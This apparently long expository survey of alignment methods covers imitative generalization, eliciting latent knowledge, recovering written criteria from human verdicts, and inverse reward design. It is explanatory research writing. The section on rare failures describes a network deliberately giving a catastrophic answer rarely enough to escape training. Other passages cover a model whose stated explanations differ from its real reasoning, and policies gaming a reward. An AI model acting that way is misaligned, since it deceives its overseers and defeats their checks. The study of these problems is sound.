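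Some wrong notes would lower the fit. If a note describes a boat detector as a pointed-ear detector, people who trust it will mislabel dogs. But a snow detector with the note "husky" would fit the training photographs perfectly, so the prior has to penalize it. Someone inspecting the network would see that nothing to do with ears, coat or tail feeds into the supposed husky detector, and would find the note implausible.

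This form also lets people leave some of the work to the network. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs. With a purely written z, she would have to work through each picture pixel by pixel, using calculations to find edges. With an annotated network, she could read that the detectors for floppy ears and a fluffy coat were active.

An annotated network is close to what the interpretability researcher Chris Olah calls *microscope AI*. In that proposal, researchers train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves instead of using the network. They don't have to deploy anything like an agent, and they can spot a concept that would generalize badly before they rely on it. Imitative generalization would search for an understandable object from the start instead of training a network and then interpreting it. It also tests an interpretation by checking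 whether people who rely on it label the training data correctly. Both proposals fail if no understandable version of the network's knowledge exists.

### Can the search find it?

Ordinary training works well because a developer can calculate how a small change to each weight affects the error, but no such calculation exists for a change of wording. Barnes and Christiano suggest having people propose and revise hypotheses, training a model to imitate how they do this, and searching among the revisions the model proposes. Developers have since built systems that search for short written criteria, so the difficulty of searching over text is a weaker objection for short texts than it was in 2020.

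The objection is still serious if z has to hold everything a large network knows. A developer can always train a network on D directly, and most will if the search takes much longer or gives worse predictions. Christiano acknowledges that people who use a few pages of notes may also predict less well than someone who has practised on D for years. His answer is the library, with debate or amplification to help people use it.

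Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Christiano told Filan that "you're completely screwed if that manual is in text". In one of his examples, a network has learned that a particular kind of curve often belongs to a book. Someone could describe the curve, but the description would be much longer than the network's own version and harder to search for. He also imagines a network that simulates atoms using a billion numbers. A person who had all those numbers could predict where the atoms will be but still couldn't tell where the people are.

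Christiano and colleagues develop this last difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which considers imitative generalization as a way to protect the diamond. They expect gradient descent to discover some things more efficiently than scientists could, even if AI assistants helped the scientists. Imitative generalization might let people adopt the best model of the world that the same amount of computing could find, then use it to run the room and report what happened there.

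But the best model of the world may have no part that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict every image from the camera without knowing whether the diamond was still there. They might come to recognize the diamond in the model by studying it, and Christiano and colleagues think this could take far less time than discovering the model did. Even so, they would face the same problem they started with, because they would have a model that predicts well but no reliable way to find out from it whether the diamond is there.

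The text could also score well if it were just an instruction to copy the output of a certain large network, a problem Barnes raises in the first interview with Filan. This instruction would fit D extremely well, but the same doubts about how the network behaves on D* would remain, so the prior would have to rule it out. Suppose that the instruction gets a log-likelihood of −100 and the best readable text gets −500 (again, invented numbers). People would then have to give the instruction a log prior more than 400 lower, and it isn't obvious that they would, since large networks are often right. Barnes hopes that whenever a network contains structure that people could understand, a text explaining that structure will score higher than the instruction, but she does not know how to represent z so that this happens.

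### Judging a very long text

The prior term is the probability that z is true as a whole. If z makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely, the prior is about 1 in 23,000. The search only compares texts, so a small prior is not a problem in itself. But the claims in a real text depend on each other, so multiplying their individual probabilities doesn't give the right number.

Geoffrey Irving, who devised debate, examined this difficulty in 2022 with Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger. He observes that people can judge a whole book, apparently using arguments that each involve only a few of its claims. So perhaps people could judge small groups of statements, and a formula could combine their judgments into a probability for the whole.

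Dividing the statements neatly into groups is unlikely to work. Language models can turn one sentence into another through many small changes, so a model that produces z on request might generate a long chain of statements that begins with the appearance of huskies and ends with the colour of ripe tomatoes. Each statement would mean almost the same thing as the next, so there would be no natural place to cut the chain, even though the first and last statements would be unrelated.

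Judgments about small groups of claims don't determine the probability of the whole text. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a text claims that the first is heads, that the second is heads, and that the two match. Any two of these claims are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last claim is instead "the two differ", each claim is still 50% likely and each pair still has probability 1/4, but the three cannot all be true. With thousands of claims, a dishonest debater could defend an impossible text by showing that every small part is plausible. Preventing this would require keeping such patterns out of z or guaranteeing that an honest debater can always expose them briefly.

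Barnes told readers with similar doubts that people need not put a number on the whole text. They only have to judge whether a change makes it more or less plausible, and a model can help them. This makes the task easier, but that judgment can still depend on claims elsewhere in the text. One reader also objected that people are bad at judging the plausibility of even simple statements, which is why they need science. Barnes replied that nobody has a better prior than the considered judgment of people with good assistance, and that those people could adopt the network's prior if they trusted it more than their own.

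Christiano has since become less hopeful that a large z can be made simple. In a later reply to a reader of *Learning the prior*, he wrote that he expected z* to be roughly as large as the network's weights and to look a lot like them. He also wondered whether the scheme in some sense only reframed the original problem. If z* does have to be that large, most of the remaining work is interpretability. The scheme would still provide a way to test an interpretation, but not to produce one.

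### Explanations that people have to use

A reader asked Barnes how this differs from the much simpler plan of training a model to forecast and explain each forecast, then rewarding it for accurate forecasts and explanations that people find plausible. She answered that nothing in this plan makes the explanation match the reasoning behind the forecast. A model could identify huskies by the snow but cite their wolf-like build in its explanations. It would get full reward on D because its answers would be right and its explanations would sound sensible, but it would misidentify a husky on grass.

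In imitative generalization, z is scored by how well people can predict labels with it. If z describes a wolf-like build, people will look for one, and if that doesn't help them label the photographs, the score falls. People then use the same text to label D*, so the explanation they approved also determines the new labels.

When the labels are an overseer's verdicts, imitative generalization can reproduce her systematic mistakes. For the rater who never looks up a journal article with a plausible title, "She prefers answers with real sources" would fit her verdicts fairly well. "She prefers answers with real sources, but she doesn't check plausible titles" would fit better, and most people would find it quite believable, so the search would probably choose it. People who used this text to predict her verdicts on D* would reproduce her mistakes, and the last network would learn them, much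 as an ordinary reward model does. But because the text states her criterion separately from her mistake, a developer could delete the part about titles and ask people to apply the rest. The developer couldn't do this with a reward model's weights.

### Rare failures

Suppose people label 10,000 cases from D* and the network then labels another 100,000. A network that deliberately gives a catastrophic answer once in every 100,000 cases has about a 90% chance of getting through training without giving one, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. It could do this without knowing whether it was in training. Drawing the training cases from the same distribution as the later ones limits how often the network fails on average, but a low average failure rate is little evidence against failures this rare.

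Christiano accepts the objection but replies that developers would still be better off than before. One common defence is to search for inputs that make a network misbehave and then train it on them. This requires someone who can recognize misbehaviour, so developers can't use it on questions that people cannot judge. If people had z*, they could judge any case from D*, and developers would face the ordinary problem of making a network reliable.

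### What a trial would have to compare

Nobody had run the full scheme when Barnes and Christiano described it. Barnes calls it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and she told Filan in April 2021 that she had no version in mind that seemed likely to work. Christiano and colleagues still considered it speculative at the end of that year, and Irving's work in 2022 was theoretical. The systems that search for short written criteria carry out only part of the scheme, so the case that it generalizes better than verdict training rests on argument and on examples like the husky.

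A fair test would need two comparison groups of human labelers, in addition to a network trained only on D. The final network learns from labels that people gave to cases in D*, and those labels alone could explain any improvement over ordinary training on D. One group should therefore label the same sample of D* without z*. The other should label it using a text that the search chose only for its fit, without the prior term. In the husky example, that text would be the snow rule, and people using it would mislabel the huskies on grass. If people labeled real data as well with such a text as with z*, their judgments of plausibility would have added nothing.

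## Recovering written criteria from a record of verdicts

Several working systems carry out part of imitative generalization by searching for a short text that explains a set of labels. Language models propose the candidate texts and apply them to the cases. People rarely judge how plausible a candidate is.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from a set of preference pairs and look for a short list of principles, which they call a constitution. The best constitution is the one that lets a language model reproduce the largest share of the original verdicts using at most n principles. Their method has five steps:

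1. A language model reads one pair and its verdict, then proposes principles that would explain the verdict, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to each pair. The principle can favour either answer or be irrelevant.
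5. The program drops principles that do not help reproduce the verdicts or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by how many verdicts they get right minus how many they get wrong, and keeps the top n.

A judging model then reads the constitution and uses it to choose between the answers in each new pair.

The ranking in step 5 favours broad principles. Findeis and colleagues looked for biases in 5,115 verdicts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. They tested the principle of selecting the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 97% of the pairs and was right on 57% of those, or about 14 more right than wrong per hundred pairs. Suppose invented sources turn up in 12 pairs out of a hundred, and the overseer always rejects them. A principle against invented sources would get 12 more right than wrong, and would rank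 below the one for overly long responses. If invented sources turned up in only 9 pairs, the program would drop the principle against them.

A judging model often agrees with people before it reads any constitution, which leaves little room for improvement. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every verdict in a set of human preferences. They built constitutions from 65 reversed pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed verdicts without a constitution and 66% with one. With 324 pairs in each set, the figures were 34% and 61%. GPT-4o's own preferences mostly conflicted with the reversed verdicts, so the improvement must have come from the constitutions. But the constitutions didn't need to contain much about the annotators' criteria, since a judge that reversed its own opinions would have agreed with 73% of the verdicts in the smaller test.

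Anthropic's Claude models could also use the best of these constitutions, with some loss of accuracy, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users who had given 9 and 12 verdicts. Each constitution helped predict its own user's verdicts but not the other user's. Because there were so few verdicts, they had to test each constitution on the same verdicts they had used to write it.

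### When principles conflict

Suppose the constitution for the rice example has three principles, which favor real sources, better prose and a warmer tone, and answer B has the better prose and the warmer tone. A majority vote of the principles picks B, but a rule that follows the most reliable principle might pick A. The constitution doesn't specify which rule to use.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters on three preference datasets. Given the same principles, a language-model judge and a majority vote chose the same answer in only 73% of held-out pairs. The judge reproduced 64.5% of people's verdicts and the majority vote 60.7%. The majority vote had reproduced 69.5% of the training verdicts, which means much of its fit did not carry over even to new pairs from the same dataset.

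The judge can ignore a poor principle or fill a gap with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy may not come from the constitution. Clifford and colleagues narrowed the difference between the judge and the majority vote by discarding weak principles early and rewriting mediocre ones using examples where they had failed. This raised the majority vote's accuracy to 64.6%, while the judge's rose only to 65.5%.

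Models also disagree about what a principle means. Two models that both rated a principle as relevant to a pair of answers disagreed more than a quarter of the time about which answer it favoured. However, a single model disagreed with itself about a fifth of the time on repeated runs, so most of the disagreement between models is probably ordinary inconsistency.

### Why a good fit does not identify the reasons

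Clifford and colleagues found that constitutions with quite different content could reproduce verdicts equally well. This is the same problem as with accuracy and length, except that the criteria are sentences instead of weights. "Prefer answers with real sources" and "prefer answers without journal citations" lead to different verdicts only on unusual pairs, such as one where an answer cites a real article. Suppose they differ on 3 of 65 test pairs, and the overseer's verdict matches the first criterion all three times. This would be weak evidence for that criterion, because three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four.

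A recovered principle may also name a spurious feature. Chatbot Arena users might prefer complete answers, which tend to be long, without liking length itself. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the annotators used any of the recovered principles. They add that a principle favouring verbosity is worth investigating even if nobody used it deliberately, since a model trained on the verdicts could still learn it. Changing only the suspected feature of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes would test the reason better than another agreement figure.

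### A prior fitted to human judgments

Inverse Constitutional AI has no term for how plausible people find a principle. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) includes such a term in its model of how people learn concepts from examples.

A language model reads the examples and proposes up to about a hundred concepts in English. Another model translates each concept into a short program that checks which cases belong to it. As in imitative generalization, Bayes' rule then weights each concept by its prior and by how well it explains the examples. The predicted probability that a new case belongs is the total weight of the concepts that include it.

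In one task, people see a few numbers between 1 and 100, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rate whether other numbers belong with them. If the examples are random members of the concept, a smaller concept gives each of them a higher probability. This range contains seven powers of two, counting 1, and fifty even numbers, so the four examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600. But the examples are about nine times more probable still under "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else", and only the prior can rule that concept out.

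Ellis computes the prior from 384 numerical features of the sentence that states the concept. He fits the weights on these features so that the whole system's predictions match the share of people who think a new case belongs to the concept. Ellis therefore infers people's prior from how they generalize, without showing them any hypotheses, whereas in imitative generalization people judge how plausible a hypothesis is.

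The larger test used data from 1,596 people who had learned 112 rules about coloured shapes. On learning curves Ellis held out, the system explained 81% of the variance in people's responses, and its accuracy was within 3% of people's accuracy. GPT-4, which supplied the proposals, matched people's responses much less closely when it answered directly. Fitting the prior was critical because a language model's ordinary sentence probabilities depended too much on wording.

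Ellis then invented two rules, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color", and tested them on 16 new people. Using the prior fitted to the old data, the system correctly predicted that people would learn the majority rule after two batches of examples. It predicted four batches for the other rule, but people needed three. In this small test, the prior also worked for rules it had not been fitted to.

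The system could also describe people's mistakes. When the correct rule was "the largest shape, provided that it is blue", people seemed to have learned "the largest of the blue shapes". Ellis could make the system slightly more accurate than people, but it then predicted their answers less well. However, rules about shapes are much easier to work with than a person's taste in prose, because they have definite answers that a program can check.

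### Dimensions drawn from a model's explanations

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use language to constrain a preference model rather than to replace it. A text encoder represents each option as 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices from one person would leave most of the 4,096 weights in a Bradley–Terry model undetermined.

For many pairs of options, a language model writes reasons for choosing each option, then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions. For moral dilemmas, these include privacy and social harmony; for films, emotional depth and action intensity. The language model then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the encoder's 4,096 numbers that best matches those comparisons. The preference model then needs to learn only ten weights, one for each direction.

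Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Everyone made twenty choices, and a third of the participants did nothing else. The others also saw three statements after each choice, describing what it suggested they liked. One group could keep or remove these statements, and the other could change them on a five-level scale. The researchers measured how well each model predicted a choice left out of its training.

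| Change to the preference model | Moral dilemmas (percentage points) | Films (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions in place of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Named dimensions plus statements kept or removed | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Named dimensions plus statements changed on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these except the −0.7 were statistically significant. Random directions are easy to beat, however, so Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten directions along which the options vary most, which a standard statistical method finds without using any explanations. The named dimensions predicted better than these on moral dilemmas and about equally well on films. For films, the benefit may therefore have come from ignoring directions in which films hardly differ. For dilemmas, the named dimensions captured only 58% as much variation as the ten directions but still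 predicted better, which suggests that the model's explanations described differences people cared about.

The film participants who could keep or remove statements preferred the profile with their edits, even though the edits did not improve its predictions. A person's endorsement of a list of criteria is therefore weak evidence that the list will predict her choices. The held-out choices were of the same kind as the others, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test whether dimensions from one domain help in another.

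### Whose prior is it?

In *From Weights to Words*, the language model wrote the ten dimensions without seeing any participant's choices. A model that does see the labels may still make little use of them when it proposes hypotheses. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) asked GPT-4o for hypotheses on five classification tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and finding pneumonia in chest X-rays. They gave the model either thirty labelled examples or only a description of the task, then used each hypothesis to classify new cases.

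The best hypotheses were 68.6% accurate whether or not the model saw the thirty examples, and the average was 62.7% with them and 62.1% without. Swapping the labels usually changed accuracy by less than three points, and human raters slightly preferred the hypotheses written without examples. Data did help with selecting hypotheses. When Liu and colleagues ranked them on separate labelled cases and had the model revise the best ones, the average rose to nearly 67%, with or without the thirty examples.

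The same split between proposing and selecting criteria may explain why Inverse Constitutional AI could follow reversed verdicts. Without the testing and filtering in steps 4 and 5, its constitutions did no better than chance on them. So the language model proposes candidate criteria, largely from its existing assumptions about what people care about, and the method uses the verdicts to select among them. It cannot recover an overseer's unusual criterion if the model never proposes it.

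A longer search can move a model further from its first ideas. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model explain why one conference paper received higher review scores than another, repeatedly showing it pairs that its earlier hypotheses had failed to explain. The model first proposed criteria such as theoretical rigour, then moved to storytelling and connections to other work. Reviewers' written comments correlated moderately with the model's initial ideas (0.49), but slightly negatively with the criteria that best explained the scores (−0.14).

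Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers reward qualities they avoid mentioning. But the model had to judge the papers on every criterion, and it may have been better at recognizing good storytelling than rigour. It was more confident in its judgments of storytelling. The twenty hypotheses together explained 97% of the pairs, but that figure means little, because a pair counted as explained if any one hypothesis fitted, and five coin tosses per pair would explain just as many by that standard.

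### Recovered criteria on new data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, tested recovered criteria on tasks less similar to the data used to recover them. Their system writes criteria for one pair at a time and revises them until a judging model reproduces the verdict. It then selects a varied set and organizes it into a *rubric*, a structured list of criteria for judging answers. They built the rubric from 70 pairs of general conversation and tested it on four benchmarks that also cover mathematics, code and safety.

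A judge based on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B averaged 81.8% with no rubric, 84.5% with Inverse Constitutional AI and 84.6% with the new rubric. The criteria transferred, but they added less than three points to the judge's accuracy. A reward model built on the same Qwen model and trained on 26 million pairs averaged 82.0%, which Xie and colleagues take as evidence that rubrics need far less data. This comparison overstates the rubric's data efficiency, because most of the judge's accuracy did not come from the 70 pairs. A related reward model built on Llama reached 90.9%.

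Rubrics drawn from GPT-4's verdicts did almost as well as those drawn from people's, at 84.4%. Xie and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, but we would also expect it if the rubrics mostly reflected the standards of the language model that wrote them, whoever gave the verdicts.

They also used the rubric-guided judge to label training pairs for another model. That model's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 54.2% to 57.0% when the scoring corrected for style, while the win rate of a model trained with the Skywork reward model fell from 55.1% to 50.3%. This suggests the rubric relied less on spurious features such as length. But the comparison figures came from another paper, and Xie and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the same judge's labels without the rubric.

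*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) tested the same judge with and without principles recovered from twenty pairs. On held-out pairs from five datasets, the principles raised its average accuracy from 77.3% to 80.6%. All of the net gain came from a dataset of secure and vulnerable code, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.7%. On the other four, the average fell from 85.3% to 84.1%. On a dataset of general requests for help, the principles scored 55%, compared with 70% for a model trained directly on preference pairs. Krishnan and colleagues think the preferences in that dataset are too varied to reduce to a few rules.

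Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of preference can be captured in written criteria. On 42 tasks, such as predicting whether a story wins an award or a journal article is widely cited, they compared models that received only scores on recovered criteria with models trained on the texts and verdicts. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgment.

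Some of the gap may reflect criteria that people apply but cannot put into words, although Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They estimated the value of criteria their search had missed and tried to remove spurious features, such as the time of day someone posted a text. Any spurious features that remained would still help the trained models, because the test cases came from the same sources as the training cases.

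## Inverse reward design: treating the written objective as evidence

The methods for recovering written criteria start from verdicts. A designer can instead start by writing her objective as a formula that adds points for some things and subtracts them for others, but she will usually leave something out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) call this formula a *proxy reward* and propose that an agent should treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. She chose the formula because it produced good behaviour in the settings she had in mind, so it provides a lot of information about what she wants in those settings and very little about what she wants in others.

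"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She has only dirt and grass in mind, and her formula works well on both. It contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally will drive through any lava in its way. A formula with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on all of Alice's maps, which have only dirt and grass, so leaving the penalty out is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

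### From a proxy to a distribution over rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells on a route. Let w* be the true weights and w̃ the weights in the proxy. An agent that optimizes w̃ in the training setting M̃ produces routes with average feature counts φ̃, which are worth w*·φ̃ to the designer. The probability that she chooses this proxy is then

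P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

The probability that the designer picks a given proxy rises exponentially with the true reward an agent earns in training by optimizing that proxy. The constant β measures how good she is at choosing. If β is zero, she picks a proxy at random, and if it is very high, she almost always picks one of the best.

Bayes' rule reverses this to give the probability that a set of weights w is the true one:

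P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior. The normalizing term Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, using the feature counts each would have produced.

Suppose Alice has only two proxies to choose from, β is 1, and every step carries a penalty of 1. With the first proxy, the robot takes a dirt path of six cells, and with the second, it takes a route of four cells, two of them grass. Alice chooses the first. Before seeing her choice, the robot considers it equally likely that a grass cell carries no extra penalty and that it carries an extra penalty of 3.

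| Extra cost of a grass cell | True reward of the dirt path | True reward of the grass route | Probability that she chooses the dirt proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −6 | −10 | 0.98 |

Her choice raises the probability of the extra cost from 50% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or 89%. The dirt path is worth −6 in both rows, so the whole change comes from Z(w), which accounts for what the other proxy would have earned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". A listener concludes that some are not red, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

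Neither route crosses lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect any number in the table. Every possible lava weight is therefore as probable as before.

With a realistic set of proxies, Z(w) is very hard to compute, because the robot must work out the best behaviour under each proxy in the sum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first sums the exponential over a random sample of proxies. The second replaces the proxies with all the routes the robot could take, which turns the problem into *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that infers a reward from demonstrations. In effect, the robot works out which route the proxy produces in training and treats it as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. This approximation makes sense because a proxy is evidence only about which behaviour is good in the training setting.

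### Planning with an unknown weight

Suppose the robot thinks a lava cell is equally likely to be worth +5, 0 or −5. A short path to the target crosses two lava cells and has a reward of −4 before counting the lava, while a detour around the lava has a reward of −7.

| Worth of a lava cell | Short path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6 | −7 |
| 0 | −4 | −7 |
| −5 | −14 | −7 |
| Average | −4 | −7 |
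| Worst case | −14 | −7 |

An agent that averages over the possibilities takes the short path, just like a robot that reads the proxy literally and gives lava a weight of 0. Maximizing the average reward is always the same as planning with the average weights, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect on what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the route whose worst case is best:

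ξ* = argmax over routes ξ of [min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ)].

In the example, the worst cases are −14 and −7, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

The planner can look for the worst set of weights for the whole route or for each step separately. Suppose a map has three unfamiliar materials, each with an independent one-in-three chance of being harmful, and the robot draws ten samples. There is a 31% chance that at least one sample marks all three materials as harmful, but a 95% chance that each material is marked harmful in at least one sample, which need not be the same sample for all three. A planner that takes the minimum at each step needs only the second condition to guard against all three materials. This planner was substantially more robust in a preliminary test, although it can be more pessimistic than any one set of weights justifies.

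The worst case also depends on where the scale has its zero. Suppose one sampled set of weights scores route A 2 points above route B, and another scores B 2 points above A. If the planner measures everything relative to A, then A scores 0 and B's worst case is −2, so it picks A. If it measures relative to B instead, it picks B. The planner therefore needs a meaningful reference point, and the one that worked best was the average behaviour the proxy produced in training. A robot with that reference point tends to fall back on its training behaviour.

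### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared how often a robot entered lava when it used inverse reward design with the cautious planner and when it optimized the proxy literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. In another version, it had two sensors that both identified every terrain correctly in training, so any split of the weight between them fitted equally well, as with accuracy and length. On the test maps, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The cautious robot went to the real target, which both sensors identified correctly.

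The harder versions had no feature for lava. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended scores were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One proxy was a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of those three terrains. The other used a classifier to label each cell as one of the three, then gave it the score for that label.

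Inverse reward design substantially reduced the share of runs that entered lava. It avoided lava reliably in the simple versions and performed similarly with the linear formula. The robot could avoid lava without a lava feature because lava differed from the other terrains in ways that were never tested on the training map, so many weights on those differences remained plausible. All the methods performed worse with the classifier, which was likely to label some lava cells as targets.

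The literal robot had neither the inference nor the caution, so this comparison does not separate their effects. A robot that refused to enter unfamiliar cells might also have avoided the lava. The inference should be more useful when a situation is new but involves only trade-offs that the proxy has already settled, because a simple novelty detector would stop the robot unnecessarily. Lavaland did not test this, and it had no human designers. In the simple versions, a program picked the proxy at random.

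### Asking about second-best options

A proxy shows which behaviour the designer considers best in training, but not how she ranks the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the weights on price and layovers until the assistant picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. She never notices that she forgot about overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picked one. Even someone who knew she chose the $7 flight couldn't tell how much she minds flying overnight.

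In their method, the assistant asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't have bought either flight, but when she chooses the second reward function, the assistant learns that she would pay extra to fly by day. After each answer, it updates its posterior as in inverse reward design, then asks the question it expects to be most informative. Learning which of ten proxies is best distinguishes ten possibilities, or 3.3 bits. Comparing them in pairs can reveal their complete ranking, which has about 3.6 million possibilities, or 22 bits.

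It also makes the normalizing term much easier to compute, since Z(w) only has to cover the few options in the question. In another kind of question, most of the weights are fixed and Alice adjusts the other one or two with sliders.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight shopping and a navigation task, each with 20 features, and measured how much reward the agent lost in 100 new settings. After as few as five questions, choosing from small random sets of options led to better results than repeatedly choosing from every possible proxy, and selecting the questions for their expected information helped further. But a program generated Alice's answers, using the same model of human error that the agent used to interpret them. Real people may make mistakes that the model does not cover.

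Questions about the training setting still cannot reveal the weight of a feature missing from it, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the agent collect new settings as it meets them and ask about those too. In simulated grid worlds, the agent quickly learned how to treat new features. Until someone answers its questions, it must rely on a cautious planner.

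### A separate proxy for each setting

Designers often find that a change that fixes the behaviour in one setting breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a separate proxy for each setting. If the designer writes each proxy independently, given what she wants, the evidence multiplies:

P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ).

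Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people for a grid-world task with five settings and 60 for a task with a simulated robot arm, which had to move around a person and a vase. Participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take and adjusted sliders until it did. Everyone designed both a single reward for all the settings and a separate reward for each one. Designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than designing a single one, and the robot lost 69.8% less reward in new settings.

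They also made the comparison fairer by applying inverse reward design to the single reward. In the grid world, this improved the single reward's results in new settings, which is some evidence that the inference helps with formulas people actually wrote. The agent planned with the average weights, so the improvement did not come from cautious planning. Separate rewards still did significantly better in both tasks.

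In follow-up studies, the advantage of separate rewards was clearest when each setting contained three or four of the five features, and mostly disappeared when a setting contained only two or all five. People found it harder to write rewards for settings where few reward functions produce the right path, but those rewards generalized better. This fits the theory, because a proxy is stronger evidence when fewer alternatives would have worked. None of these studies tested for forgotten dangers, since Ratner and colleagues chose the correct behaviour and showed it to participants.

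### Language models and learned rewards

The same reasoning could apply to a written rubric. Suppose a developer gives an answer one point for every real source it cites, and tests this rule on answers with up to three sources. A model trained on the rule might write answers that cite forty. The rule gives such an answer forty points, but a rule that stopped counting at three would have given each of her test answers the same score as her rule did. A model that took this into account would not assume she wants forty sources.

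Direct applications of this kind are rare, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The closest relative is probably *The Alignment Auditor*, in which Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use a language model's behaviour, rather than a written objective, to infer what its training has rewarded. They collect pairs of outputs, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from the same model before that training. They then compute a posterior over reward weights, assuming that the trained model's output is usually better. The posterior narrows as they add data, and high uncertainty identifies prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. When they trained the original model on the average of the posterior, its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

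Other researchers have adapted the cautious planner to learned reward models, whose scores become unreliable under optimization. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace an answer's uncertain score r with

−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)],

where E is the average over the possible scores and τ sets the degree of caution. A very large τ gives the ordinary average, and a τ close to zero gives the worst case. Applied to the short path across the lava, the formula gives −5.6 when τ is 20 and −7.1 when τ is 10. The detour costs 7, so the first robot would cross the lava and the second would not. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a related method, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty before picking the highest-scoring of several answers.

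These methods estimate where a learned score might be wrong, so they allow the same kind of caution as inverse reward design. They do not make the same inference, because they do not model which settings the designer had in mind or what else she could have written.

### What the method has to assume

The robot's uncertainty is useful only if some reward function it considers is close to the true one. Suppose it considers only linear functions of brightness. Grass has a brightness of 1 and should score −1, while dirt has a brightness of 2 and should score 0. The only linear formula that fits both is "brightness minus 2". If lava has a brightness of 3, the formula gives it +1, and even a cautious robot drives into the lava because it is certain of this score. Mindermann and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations where the true reward included interactions between features but the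 agent considered only weighted sums. The agent became confident but still chose badly in new settings.

The inference also depends on how competent the robot thinks the designer is. In the grass example, a β of 0.1 would raise the probability of the extra cost only from 50% to 57%, while a β of 5 would raise it above 99.99%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the designer's errors as random but acknowledge that real errors may be systematic. For example, a person who writes separate rewards for five settings may forget the same thing each time. If each proxy were as informative as the one in the grass example, the five together would give odds of about 38,000 to one, making the robot nearly certain of a conclusion based on one repeated mistake.

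Designers may not even get good behaviour in the setting they wrote the reward for. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which language models write reward functions for simulated robots and revise them after seeing the results. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two researchers who rated videos of the robots judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made a robot hop backwards or rock in place earned comparable rewards for walking and crawling.

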